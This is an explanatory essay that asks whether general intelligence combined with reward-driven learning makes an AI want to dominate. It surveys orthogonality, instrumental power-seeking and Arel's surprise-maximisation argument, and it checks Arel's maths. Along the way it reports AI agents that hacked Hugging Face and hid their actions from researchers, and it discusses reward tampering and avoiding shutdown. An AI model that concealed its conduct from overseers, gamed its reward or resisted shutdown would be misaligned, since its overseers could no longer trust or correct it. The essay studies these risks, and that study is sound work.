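# Does learning from reward and punishment make an intelligent agent want to dominate?

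## The inference under test and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a computer program by reward and punishment. The program acts, receives a number that rates the result, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that scored well. Engineers have used the method on game-playing programs and robots, and they now use it on the large language models behind AI assistants. Some researchers have argued that a program trained this way, once it was as broadly capable as a person, would come into conflict with people or try to rule them. In one line, the inference runs:

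> An agent is generally intelligent; it learns from reward and punishment; therefore it will want to dominate.

The engineer Itamar Arel wrote in *Reward-Driven Learning and the Threat of an Adversarial Artificial General Intelligence Singularity* (2011) that one can argue such a conflict is "inescapable". Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun replied to fears of this general kind in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American, and denied that intelligence by itself produces a drive to dominate.

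Neither premise mentions power, so the conclusion also needs a reason why an intelligent learner of this sort would end up wanting it. What would refute the inference depends on the meaning of "will". If it means "must", one generally intelligent, reward-trained agent with no wish to dominate would be enough. If it means "usually will" or "might", one exception wouldn't refute the inference, and the question becomes how often, and under what conditions, intelligent, reward-trained agents want to dominate.

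### How reinforcement learning works

The method involves an agent, which makes choices, and an environment, which is everything the agent acts on. The agent observes its situation, picks an action, and gets back a new situation and a single number, the reward. This loop repeats, often millions of times. The reward function is the rule that turns what happened into a number. For a chess program, it might give 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Punishment is just a negative reward, or a lower one than the agent could have had.

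An agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, and training changes the policy so that the agent collects more reward. A good policy has to take later rewards into account, because an action that brings no reward now may lead to a large one later. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, distinguishes reward, which measures performance at the moment, from the value of a situation, which is all the reward the agent can expect to accumulate from there on.

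Later rewards usually count for less. The designer picks a discount factor, written γ, between 0 and 1, and multiplies each reward by γ once for every step of delay. If the rewards are r₀ now, r₁ on the next step and so on, the quantity to maximise is the expected total of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Suppose an agent has two buttons. The left one gives a reward of 1 at once and ends the game. The right one gives nothing at once and a reward of 2 on the next step. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the left button is worth 1 and the right button is worth 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the best policy is to press right. If γ were below 0.5, pressing left would be better. A longer delay can also change the answer. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 2 is worth about 1.06 after six steps but only 0.96 after seven, so an agent facing a seven-step wait should press left. Punishment can have the same effect, since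 an immediate punishment of 1 for pressing right lowers that button's value to −1 + 1.8 = 0.8.

A new agent knows none of these numbers and has to discover them by pressing buttons. In one standard method, Q-learning, it keeps an estimate of the value of each action. After each try it moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward it just received plus γ times its current estimate for the situation it landed in. If every estimate starts at 0 and moves halfway each time, learning goes like this:

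| Tries of each button | Estimate for left | Estimate for right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 1.24 |
| Very many | 1.00 | 1.80 |

The left button looks better for the first two rounds because the reward of 2 first raises the agent's estimate for the situation where the agent receives it, and affects the estimate for the right button only on the next try. An agent that always pressed the button with the higher estimate could settle on the left one after one press and never discover the reward of 2. Designers therefore make agents explore, for instance by having them choose at random a small fraction of the time.

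Kevin Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a slightly larger case with three squares in a row, an exit at each end, and a reward of 1 for leaving by one particular exit. With the discount factor γ at 0, only the square next to that exit has any value. With γ at 1, the agent has no reason to hurry, and from the middle square both directions look equally good because it can always turn back. With γ at 0.9, the squares are worth 1, 0.9 and 0.81, from nearest to farthest, and the agent takes the shortest way out. Murphy notes that the designer chooses the discount as well as the reward function, so an agent's patience is a setting separate from its intelligence. This matters for domination because an agent with γ near 0 would have no use for a long campaign for power, which takes effort early and brings reward late.

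Murphy also devotes a chapter to language models, which first learn to predict text, most of it written by people. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, with a reward that may come from human ratings, another model's ratings, or an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct. So the premise about learning from reward is at least partly true of AI systems in everyday use.

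Some researchers think the two premises are more closely related than they look. In 2021, David Silver and colleagues proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. An older idea, the reward hypothesis, holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising a running total of reward. Murphy remarks that whether this is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes".

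A trained agent's goal can differ from its reward function. Textbook language makes it easy to assume they are the same. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, for example, says that the reward signal defines the goal of the agent. This works as a description of the task, because the designer specifies what will score and training grades the agent against it, but it doesn't establish what the finished agent is trying to do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that rewards are stand-ins for what people want, and that training rewards a system for what it does, while why it does it remains largely unknown.

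### Intelligence, final goals and instrumental goals

"Intelligence" here means the ability to find effective means to goals across many kinds of problem. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word similarly in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. The definition doesn't specify what the goals are. Bostrom also argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, a claim known as the orthogonality thesis.

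A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps towards another goal. Bostrom's example of an instrumental goal is filing a tax return. Nearly everyone in a modern society files one, but humans have no drive to fill in tax forms. They file because not filing brings trouble that would get in the way of other things they want. We can tell the two kinds apart by imagining that the goal no longer helps towards anything else. If income tax were abolished, people would stop filing, but a parent who wants a child to be happy would still want that after learning that the child's happiness brings the parent no further benefit.

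The same thing can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another. People seem to value their own survival partly for its own sake. Bostrom points out that a designer could build a machine that places no final value on surviving, and it might still avoid being switched off because it could not finish its work once off. The two motives could produce the same behavior for a long time.

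Here, an agent wants something if it dependably chooses actions that bring it about and changes its methods when circumstances change, whether or not it has feelings. Bostrom is wary of calling instrumental goals "drives", since the word suggests an inner tug that willpower sometimes resists. "Drive to dominate" is best kept for a final goal of having power or rank over others.

### Three meanings of "dominate"

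A member of a residents' committee might fight hard to become chair with no plans for the building, because he likes people having to ask his permission. If the committee adopted every decision he would have made but chose someone else as chair, he would still feel he had lost. He wants power or rank for its own sake, and the inference, taken literally, implies that an intelligent machine would too.

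Suppose a woman has taken over all the arrangements for a family holiday because nobody booked the ferry last year. She holds the tickets, the passwords and the shared bank card, and she overrules her brothers. She seeks and gets control as a means of making sure the trip is properly arranged. If somebody reliable offered to do the job, she would hand everything over with relief.

Much of the current worry about AI concerns the holiday organiser's kind of control. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes power-seeking as a tendency to gather resources and keep options open in pursuit of whatever goal a system has, and adds that this is "specifically not about robots wanting to dominate humans". Its example is a system that manages a company's supply chain and finds that having more resources and staying in operation help it do so. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026)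 quotes Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI, predicting that a much smarter AI will often take control from people "because that's the way to get stuff done".

Hinton doesn't always make clear which motive he means. According to Fortune, he has also predicted that superintelligent AI will have "a strong desire to survive", which could be a final goal or a means to one.

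Somebody can also simply have power over others. If a remote town has only one factory, no union and no law against unfair dismissal, the factory's owner can sack any worker for any reason. She may be kind, she may never have sacked anybody, and she may not even have sought the position, but her workers still watch what they say in front of her. Many political philosophers would call this domination, whatever the owner wants. Dorothea Gädeke, in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, quotes Philip Pettit's well-known definition that one person has dominating power over another to the extent that they can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain of the other's choices. Under this definition, the power counts even if nobody uses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) gives the examples of a "benevolent" slaver who leaves the enslaved alone and a man in a patriarchal society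 who rejects its rules but still holds unjust power over women.

Philosophers disagree about how widely this idea applies. A class of students could drive their professor out of the room if they all chose to, but it would be odd to conclude that students dominate every professor. One answer in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that a group dominates only if its members have worked out how to act together, or are about to. Philosophers also disagree about whether a dominator has to be an agent. The encyclopedia mentions warehouse and delivery workers whose hours and penalties are set by an algorithm, with no way to contest the result. Philosophers in Pettit's tradition would look for the people or organisations behind the software, while others accept that a system can dominate without anyone in particular doing so.

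An AI could have unchecked power, and so be in a position to dominate in the factory owner's sense, without wanting to be in that position. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) assumes an artificial general intelligence (AGI) with the capacity to dominate humanity, and treats whether its goals fit with human ones as a separate question. If they do fit, there is a further problem, since the people who direct the AGI would hold extraordinary power themselves.

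These meanings are easy to confuse in an argument about a real event. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Ma reports Hinton's observation that the agents had instructions to work out how to exploit a software flaw, and that they went on to cooperate and conspire to hide what they did from human researchers. LeCun attributed the episode to bad engineering. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, quotes him saying that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes, the sealed test environments meant to hold them, were leaky. The two men disagree sharply about how worried to be, but both trace the agents' conduct to a task that people set, and neither explanation requires an agent that enjoys power. This doesn't make the hack harmless,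 but on either account it is poor evidence for a drive to dominate.

### Five routes to the conclusion

There are five main ways to fill the gap between the premises and the conclusion. More than one could operate in the same system.

1. Intelligence itself: a wish for power would come with greater ability, whatever goals the agent started with.
2. The form of reward learning: any agent that maximises reward would come to see people as rivals or obstacles, no matter what the reward was for.
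3. The content of the reward: designers would reward beating, outranking or controlling others, on purpose or by accident, and the agent would come to want those things.
4. Selection among systems: where some AI systems spread and others disappear, those that grab resources and influence would become common, even if no designer intended it.
5. Control as a means: an agent with some quite different final goal would seek power because power helps, the idea to which *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) traces the leading arguments that misaligned AI will seek power over people.

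## The orthogonality thesis: whether intelligence fixes goals

The orthogonality thesis is the standard reason for thinking that intelligence itself does not make an agent want power. If intelligence did, the inference would hardly need its premise about reward and punishment.

### Bostrom's thesis and its exceptions

Bostrom asks the reader to picture a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. The axes are orthogonal, meaning at right angles, so moving along one doesn't move you along the other. Each point represents an agent with a particular combination of intelligence and final goals, and according to the thesis nearly every combination is possible. A superintelligent agent's only final goal could therefore be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or to make as many paperclips as possible.

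Intelligence in Bostrom's sense is only skill at finding means to a goal, which makes the orthogonality thesis less strange than it sounds. Someone who knows the whole railway timetable can work out how to reach any station in the country, but knowing the timetable doesn't determine where they want to go.

Bostrom avoids calling skill at planning "rationality", since some philosophers think rationality requires more than that. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except for any that will fall on a Tuesday. When he plans ahead, he prefers agony on a Tuesday to a twinge on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but points out that the man could still be superb at planning, which is what matters for predicting what he can do to the world.

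The thesis has exceptions. A very simple mind may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. A mind that urgently wants to be stupid, and can alter itself, will soon become less intelligent. But a wish to dominate isn't hard to store and doesn't make an agent stupid, and the same is true of having no such wish. So these exceptions don't rule out a highly intelligent agent that wants to dominate or an equally intelligent one that doesn't.

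Bostrom suspects that people misjudge machines by projecting human motives onto them. He borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. Covers of old science fiction magazines sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress, which assumes that the monster would find a human woman attractive. Someone who assumes that a clever machine would want to be in charge may also be projecting a human motive.

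### Can reasoning alone make anyone want something?

The dispute is much older than computers. Hume argued in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his eighteenth-century *Treatise of Human Nature*, that reasoning alone never moves anyone to act. His example is a merchant who adds up what he owes only because he wants to pay his debt and carry on trading. If he wanted neither, the total would not move him to do anything. Hume concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". By passions he meant desires in general, including calm ones such as kindness to children.

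Hume allowed that reasoning can change a desire in two ways. It can show that the desire depends on a false belief, as when a man wants a fruit because he expects it to be delicious and then learns that it isn't. It can also show that his plan for getting what he wants won't work. Hume held that a desire involving neither mistake is not contrary to reason, even if it is a preference for the destruction of the whole world over a scratched finger.

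If Hume was right, no amount of intelligence could produce a wish to dominate, or a wish to be good, where there was no desire to start from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes his view as probably still the dominant one. Opponents such as Thomas Nagel, John McDowell and Thomas Scanlon hold that a moral belief can motivate someone without any earlier desire. Some opponents think that believing you ought to keep a promise moves you directly, and others think that the belief produces a desire to keep it, which then moves you.

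Bostrom's thesis could be true even if Hume is wrong about this. An agent's moral beliefs might give it some motivation, but it might also have a standing desire for paperclips strong enough to override them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost all philosophers today agree that grasping what morality requires doesn't produce an overriding motive to do it. So even if Nagel and the others are right, a machine could know that it ought to keep a promise, be slightly moved by this, and break the promise anyway.

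### Armstrong's argument for arbitrary goals

Bostrom argues for the thesis only briefly. His Oxford colleague Stuart Armstrong defends it at much greater length in *General Purpose Intelligence*. Armstrong first admits that the thesis is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. He excludes those goals, along with any that are extremely complicated, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down. He argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal.

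Armstrong starts with ideal agents that have no limits on their computing power. The best-known is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent that is as good as any agent could be at collecting reward. No computer could finish AIXI's calculation, but the definition works whatever the reward is for. Armstrong also imagines a supercomputer outside the universe that can predict everything inside it and advises an obedient agent there. Its advice would be equally good for almost any goal the agent had.

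The next step extends the argument from ideal agents to machines that could physically exist. Suppose an ideal agent wanted as many paperclips as possible and tried to design a machine that could run in our universe and would pursue the same goal. If the agent would succeed, then such a machine is physically possible, even though the agent isn't, because the design would work whether or not its designer could exist.

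Armstrong argues that anyone who objects that the designer would fail has to believe there is some goal G that no efficient agent in the real world could have. They also have to believe that a human society with a million years, enormous resources and every incentive couldn't build a machine that pursued G, and that no pattern of reinforcement learning or evolutionary pressures could produce one. Even a whole society that badly wanted to achieve G would have to be unable to do so effectively. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong, and they are hard to believe for a goal like making paperclips.

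One weakness in this argument is that a society might pursue G only because somebody had threatened it, and then G would be a means to staying alive. Armstrong answers by building the threat into the machine. One simple component measures progress towards G and punishes the rest of the machine when progress is poor. The machine as a whole then pursues G, though its clever part may want only to avoid punishment.

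For superhuman machines that people might actually build, his best argument concerns what he calls an Oracle, a system that correctly predicts what would happen if somebody took a given action. A simple program could query the Oracle about each available plan and choose the one that leads to the most paperclips. Together, the two would be superhumanly good at making paperclips. Changing one line would make the program choose the plan that feeds the most people, or the plan that puts the most people under its command, and the part that makes the predictions would stay the same. To reject the thesis, you'd have to think that accurate prediction works only in the service of certain goals.

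For machines that people could build, Armstrong claims only that high intelligence puts very little constraint on an agent's goals, not that he has proved the thesis. He also repeats a commentator's question about how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. The question suggests that getting better at chess wouldn't by itself make a computer charitable, and the same reasoning applies to wanting power over others.

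### Possible minds and probable minds

The thesis that Bostrom and Armstrong defend is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely. Similarly, a pack of cards can be in any order, but a new pack is nearly always sorted by suit. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis doesn't imply that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal would be easy in practice. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* points out that many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", which would make the thesis a claim about which minds are likely. That reading can easily lead people to think that a well-behaved AI would be a fluke.

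If a highly intelligent agent can have almost any final goal, it can have one that doesn't involve ruling anybody. The claim about possible minds is therefore enough to show that intelligence doesn't guarantee a drive to dominate. But anyone who uses the thesis to dismiss the idea of a robot tyrant can't also rely on the robot's intelligence to make it benevolent. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists human welfare, the objective moral good and an aversion to power among the final goals that we can't count on a very intelligent system to have. An agent with a harmless final goal might still seek control as a means to it.

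Which goals are likely depends on how people build and train the system, and some designs can't hold every goal. AIXI, for example, is usually defined as receiving reward as part of its input and choosing actions only to maximize the total reward it receives. Suppose its builders want paperclips, so they set up a camera that sends a reward of 1 for every paperclip in view. AIXI will make paperclips as long as that is the best way to increase its total reward. If it could reach the camera, it might get more reward by holding up a photograph of many paperclips. Its builders would have to change AIXI's definition to make it care about the paperclips themselves.

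This leaves a gap in Armstrong's use of AIXI, because an agent that is rewarded for achieving a goal doesn't necessarily have that goal. His example of an imaginary supercomputer avoids the problem because the obedient agent has the goal and the supercomputer only gives advice. A limit on one design doesn't refute a thesis about all possible agents, but it matters a lot to anyone who has to use that design.

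Jessica Taylor, a critic of the thesis, gives a more practical example in *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis*. Engineers who want an agent to beat the video game Minecraft could reward it only for beating the game, but this fails in practice. The agent is much more likely to win if they reward it for exploring and gathering resources instead. So with this way of building agents, an agent's ability depends on what it is rewarded for.

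Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, thinks that reinforcement learning mostly supports the thesis. Engineers can train a system to excel at almost any reward function, including very silly ones. Some game-playing agents have become very skilled at moving in circles to collect points forever. Dung concedes that the reward mustn't be too rare, which fits Taylor's example. He also leaves open whether a wide variety of reward functions could produce an agent that is good at a wide range of complex real-world tasks. If only a few could, general intelligence would somewhat limit goals, at least in systems trained by reinforcement learning.

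### Would a clever agent think better of its goal?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for AI catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that people would lose control depends on the machine having general intelligence like ours, only more of it, while the claim that the machine could have any goal at all depends on a narrower, purely instrumental kind of intelligence. They reason that people sometimes ask whether what they are doing is worth doing, so a superintelligent machine, which is supposed to be better than people at nearly every kind of thinking, should be able to ask this too.

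Müller and Cannon use chess to illustrate the difficulty. A program that knows only the board is no threat. It becomes dangerous only if it can look beyond the board and realise that it could also win by seizing more electricity or killing its opponents. But an adult playing chess with a small child can look beyond the board too, and may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can see that killing everyone would help it win couldn't also see that some things matter more than winning.

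The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could certainly think about whether to change its goal, but it would judge any alternative by the goal it already has. A paperclip-maximising agent might wonder whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, but its only standard of "better" is the number of paperclips. Switching to ecosystems would nearly always mean fewer paperclips, so the agent would keep its current goal.

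People reason this way too. Suppose somebody offers a father a pill that would make him stop caring about his daughter and devote himself entirely to stamp collecting. He may understand the offer perfectly and even believe he'd be more content afterwards. He still refuses, because he judges the offer by what he cares about now.

Häggström allows for exceptions. A more powerful machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip it could find unless the agent changed its goal, and promise to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did. The agent would then agree to change, because that would result in more paperclips.

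People do revise their deepest aims, and Häggström suggests that this is partly because we aren't sure what our final goals are, or whether we have any. His reply works best for an agent with one clear goal. An agent with several vague, conflicting goals can use some of them to criticise the others. For example, a woman who wants to be both rich and a good friend may notice that her work is ruining her friendships and decide that she doesn't want so much money. If future AI systems have similarly messy bundles of goals, reflection could change those goals a great deal, though not necessarily for the better.

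Häggström also says he would be wrong only if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them compelled the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. If all three were true, a superintelligent agent would give up the wish to dominate unless domination was right. People might still not be safe, because it might be morally better to turn our atoms into something else.

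Part of this dispute is about words. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) uses "wisdom" for the ability to ask whether a goal deserves pursuit, and treats it as separate from intelligence, the ability to pursue a given goal well. Müller and Cannon would count both abilities as general intelligence. Either usage is fine if it stays the same throughout an argument. If intelligence includes good judgement about goals, a machine's brilliance at mathematics, hacking and persuasion doesn't by itself show that the machine is intelligent.

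### Moral insight as part of intelligence

In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, Railton (2020) offers a different reason to expect intelligence and morality to go together. He suggests that children may learn to notice and respond to things like harm and unfairness through the same kind of learning that teaches them how the world works. Other people are the most important part of an infant's surroundings, so the infant has to work out what they want, believe and intend. By three or four, children will question an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair.

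Railton's evidence for a connection includes research on psychopathy. This research finds that psychopaths have serious problems with attention, impulse control, and foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves, contrary to their popular image as cool and calculating. If moral sensitivity and general problem-solving have a common source, it may be hard to remove one without damaging the other.

Railton also discusses the awkward case of people with "Machiavellian" personalities, who can be quite intelligent and do well for a long time by taking advantage of others. He answers that exploiting a community is easier than building one that is good at gaining knowledge. For instance, self-driving cars that pooled their data would learn to drive safely much sooner than cars that each kept it to gain an advantage. This is a good argument that cooperative groups learn more, but it doesn't show that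 a very clever member of such a group must be moral.

Dung replies that an agent can understand morality without caring about it. A superintelligence might write the world's best ethics papers and always give the right answer about what somebody ought to do, while its only final goal was to make paperclips. Some philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely judge an action to be right without having some motivation to do it. Dung points out that this is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine said that killing was wrong and then killed everyone to make paperclips, these philosophers would conclude that it hadn't meant what it said, but that wouldn't make the machine any less dangerous.

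This is a convincing answer to anyone who thinks moral knowledge must bring moral motives. It is less convincing against Railton, because the sensitivity he has in mind includes responding appropriately as well as noticing, and he suggests that the two may grow together as an agent learns. Dung accepts that Railton isn't claiming this happens necessarily. Finding out whether it happens in machines requires experiments. Evidence from psychopathy can't settle the question, because a disorder can impair several abilities in a human brain even if a machine could have any of them without the rest.

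*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which tests language models on dilemmas from science fiction, reports that its data appear to challenge the orthogonality thesis, because systems that approach general intelligence seem to acquire common sense naturally. But human writing and human ratings have already shaped these models, so their good answers may have little to do with intelligence. Good answers also don't establish that a system has moral goals, since Dung's amoral superintelligence would give them too.

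*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues from biology that evolved intelligence always comes with values, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That is a good reason to expect intelligent animals to care about food and safety, but it doesn't show that a machine with a different history would care about the same things. An animal can also want to survive without being kind or ambitious.

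### Does a literal-minded superintelligence make sense?

In a well-known kind of story, programmers tell a superintelligent AI to make people happy, and it puts everyone on a dopamine drip. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) calls such stories incoherent because the machine is clever enough to overpower the human race but can't see that the programmers didn't mean this.

Richard Loosemore argues that the machine would know that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities contain errors, and that it often has to stop a calculation early. Its programmers could then explain that the drip plan results from exactly this sort of error. The story works only if the machine replies that it doesn't care. According to Loosemore, it would then be treating its conclusion as infallible while knowing that its reasoning is fallible. He expects a machine in that position to notice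 the contradiction and redesign itself to take more of the context into account.

Yudkowsky, whom Loosemore quotes at length, thinks this view assumes a ghost in the machine, a well-meaning reader inside the AI who checks the code and fixes the programmers' mistakes. An AI has no such reader unless somebody builds one, and the builder can make mistakes there too. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) argues against a strong form of the thesis but agrees with the usual short reply to arguments like Loosemore's: "The genie can know what you meant and still not care."

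Who is right depends on the machine's final goal. If the goal is to do what the programmers meant, their horror at the drip is an excellent reason to stop, and ignoring it would be a mistake by the machine's own standards. If the goal is to produce a certain chemical state in human brains, their horror is not in itself a reason to stop. The machine has no false belief to correct, and it may know quite well what the programmers meant.

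Loosemore has a stronger argument about which machines are likely. He was mainly attacking the idea of a rigid system that reasons from explicit rules, and he expected better of systems that weigh many soft constraints at once, as brains and neural networks do. Language models are neural networks, and they are good at working out what people mean. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* discusses simple agents that pursue the wrong goal in a new setting, such as by collecting keys and ignoring the chests, and points out that any current language model could explain why this is a mistake. A superintelligence that misunderstands its instructions like a fairy-tale genie therefore looks unlikely, but it is still possible that one would understand them and do something else.

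### Would a thin goal last?

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that a highly intelligent paperclip-maximiser is possible, but argues that we should not expect an agent that reflects on itself and keeps improving to keep such a narrow goal.

One reason the essay gives is that a paperclip is a human-scale concept, so the agent must keep working out what counts as one as its understanding of physics changes. It also argues that a rival that valued intelligence and keeping its options open for their own sake would avoid this extra work, and so should win over time. The essay compares this to people, whose inherited taste for status and exploration has led to rockets, category theory and expeditions to Antarctica.

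How much this matters depends on the size of the handicap. If keeping its paperclip goal makes a system's growth rate 1% lower than its rival's, the system will still have grown about 870,000-fold by the time the rival has grown a million-fold. To drive it out, the rival would need a much larger advantage, or a contest that a small lead is enough to win. The paperclip system can also pursue intelligence as a means, as the essay concedes, and Häggström's reason for protecting its goal against change still applies.

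According to the essay, evidence against its view would include increasingly capable models that kept their literal training targets through large changes in how they understood the world, and intelligence-seeking agents that regularly lost to agents with rigid, narrow goals. One reader commented that ants are enormously successful without being clever, and suggested that a world where programs need few resources and copy quickly might favour huge numbers of simple ones.

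Müller and Cannon's argument and Railton's both lead towards kindness, but this essay predicts that the winners will want ever more intelligence and capability, and might be completely indifferent to whether people survive. Of all the objections to the thesis, it comes closest to supporting the inference, because things that an agent first wanted as means, such as resources and its own survival, would become final goals. But an agent that wants endless computing power could push people aside without caring whether anybody obeyed it, so this still wouldn't be a drive to dominate. The pressure would also come mainly from competition between systems. The essay replies that even a system with no rivals left would have to keep improving to repair itself and guard against new threats. That would make intelligence useful to it, but its final goal could still be to make paperclips.

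## Itamar Arel's argument that reward-driven learning makes conflict inevitable

Even if intelligence doesn't determine an agent's goals, the way the agent learns might. In 2011, Itamar Arel wrote that one could argue that conflict between humans and a reward-driven system was "inescapable" if people let the system evolve. He made the full case in a 2012 book chapter, *The Threat of a Reward-Driven Adversarial Artificial General Intelligence*, which opens with the stronger claim that an adversarial relationship with humans is "in fact inevitable" if AGI is based on reinforcement learning.

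Arel's machine has two parts. A deep neural network works out the state of the world from raw observations, such as camera images, and a reinforcement learner decides what to do. Arel doesn't specify what the machine is rewarded for, and his argument doesn't depend on it. If the argument works, it applies to a machine rewarded for growing tomatoes as much as to one rewarded for winning wars.

### Rewards, expectations and surprises

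Arel starts from the usual discounted total of rewards and finds it short-sighted. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 1 that is a hundred steps away counts for about 0.00003 now, while people and other mammals often plan much further ahead. A designer could simply raise γ, since at 0.999 the same reward would count for about 0.90. Arel instead proposes that the agent should maximise the expected total of

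(r₀ − ρ₀) + (r₁ − ρ₁) + (r₂ − ρ₂) + …

Here rₖ is the reward at step k and ρₖ is a moving average of the rewards so far, which serves as the agent's expectation. The agent updates it by the rule

ρₖ = (1 − α)ρₖ₋₁ + αrₖ

where α is a number between 0 and 1. If α is 0.1, the expectation moves a tenth of the way towards each new reward. Arel calls the difference between reward and expectation a "surprise", which is positive when things go better than expected.

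Suppose an agent that expects nothing starts to receive a reward of 1 on every step:

| Step | Reward | Expectation | Surprise | Total surprise so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1.71 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 2.44 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 5.86 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 8.95 |

By step 50, the same reward has almost no effect. Arel compares this to a person who stops being delighted by a bonus once it comes every month. He concludes that the agent will keep striving however well it does, and that this process is "unbounded". He argues that if such an agent had much more powerful means of acting than people have, it might decide that people were too often "hurdles in its path of self-improvement" and so treat them as an adversary. He expects the hostility to be mutual, because people would see the machine as a threat and call for its elimination.

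### Is the striving unbounded?

Some algebra shows how much surprise the agent can collect. Putting the rule for ρₖ into the surprise gives

rₖ − ρₖ = (1 − α)(rₖ − ρₖ₋₁)

and the same rule gives the change in the expectation:

ρₖ − ρₖ₋₁ = α(rₖ − ρₖ₋₁)

Dividing one by the other shows that each surprise is a fixed multiple of the latest rise in the expectation:

rₖ − ρₖ = ((1 − α)/α)(ρₖ − ρₖ₋₁)

When we add up the surprises, all the expectations in between cancel out, just as a hiker's ups and downs cancel out and leave only the difference in height between the start and the finish. The total is

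((1 − α)/α)(ρ_final − ρ_start)

When α is 0.1, the multiple is 9. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the expectation starts at 0, the total can never exceed 9, however long the agent runs.

Under the formula, a successful agent also has little left to gain. Once its expectation has reached 0.99, it can gain at most another 0.09, but it could lose 8.91 if its rewards stopped. It therefore has much more reason to protect the rewards it already gets than to seek larger ones. Such an agent wouldn't be insatiable, but it could still be dangerous if people threatened its supply of reward.

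Total surprise can grow without limit only if the reward can too. Suppose the reward is the number of paperclips made in the past hour, and it rises by one every hour forever. The surprise then settles at 9 an hour, so the total keeps growing. If production instead held steady at a million paperclips an hour, the total would reach 9 million at most.

Arel may have meant only that the agent always prefers a higher rate of reward to a lower one. That is true as long as a higher rate is available. Starting from an expectation of 0, a policy whose reward settles at 0.9 earns a total of 8.1, and one that settles at 0.8 earns 7.2. But any agent that maximises reward has this preference, whether or not it gets used to its gains. A chess program always prefers a win to a draw, but it can gain nothing more from a game it has won.

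Taken literally, the formula is also a strange thing to maximise, because an agent can score higher with much less reward. An agent that gets nothing for 950 steps and then a reward of 1 at each of the next 50 scores 8.95. An agent that gets 1 at each of the first 950 steps and then nothing for 50 scores about 0.05, although it collects nineteen times as much reward.

### What prediction errors are for

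Arel supports his claim about surprises with temporal-difference learning, a family of methods that includes the Q-learning described earlier. After each try, the agent moves its estimate part of the way towards a new target. The gap between the estimate and the target is the prediction error, which can naturally be called a surprise because it is positive when things turn out better than the agent had estimated. The agent uses the error to correct its estimate, though, and doesn't choose actions to make it large.

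The agent with two buttons illustrates this. Its successive errors for the left button were 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. After many tries, its estimates for both buttons are accurate, so the errors are nearly zero. The agent still presses the right button, because its estimate is 1.8 for that button and 1 for the left.

If rewards are partly random, an agent's prediction errors continue after learning but average out to zero. Suppose one button gives a reward of 2 half the time and nothing otherwise, another always gives 1.2, and pressing either ends the game. Once the agent has learned the average reward for each button, its errors on the first are +1 and −1 equally often, and it makes none on the second. The average error is zero for both, so an agent that cared only about average error would have no reason to prefer either, while a reward-maximising agent would choose the second.

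Moving averages like Arel's also have a standard use in reinforcement learning. In *Reward Centering*, Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) study agents whose task never ends and whose goal is the highest average reward per step. This goal counts early and late rewards equally, so it addresses Arel's complaint about discounting without requiring the agent to get used to its gains. The agent still subtracts a running average of its rewards from each new reward, but only to make learning easier.

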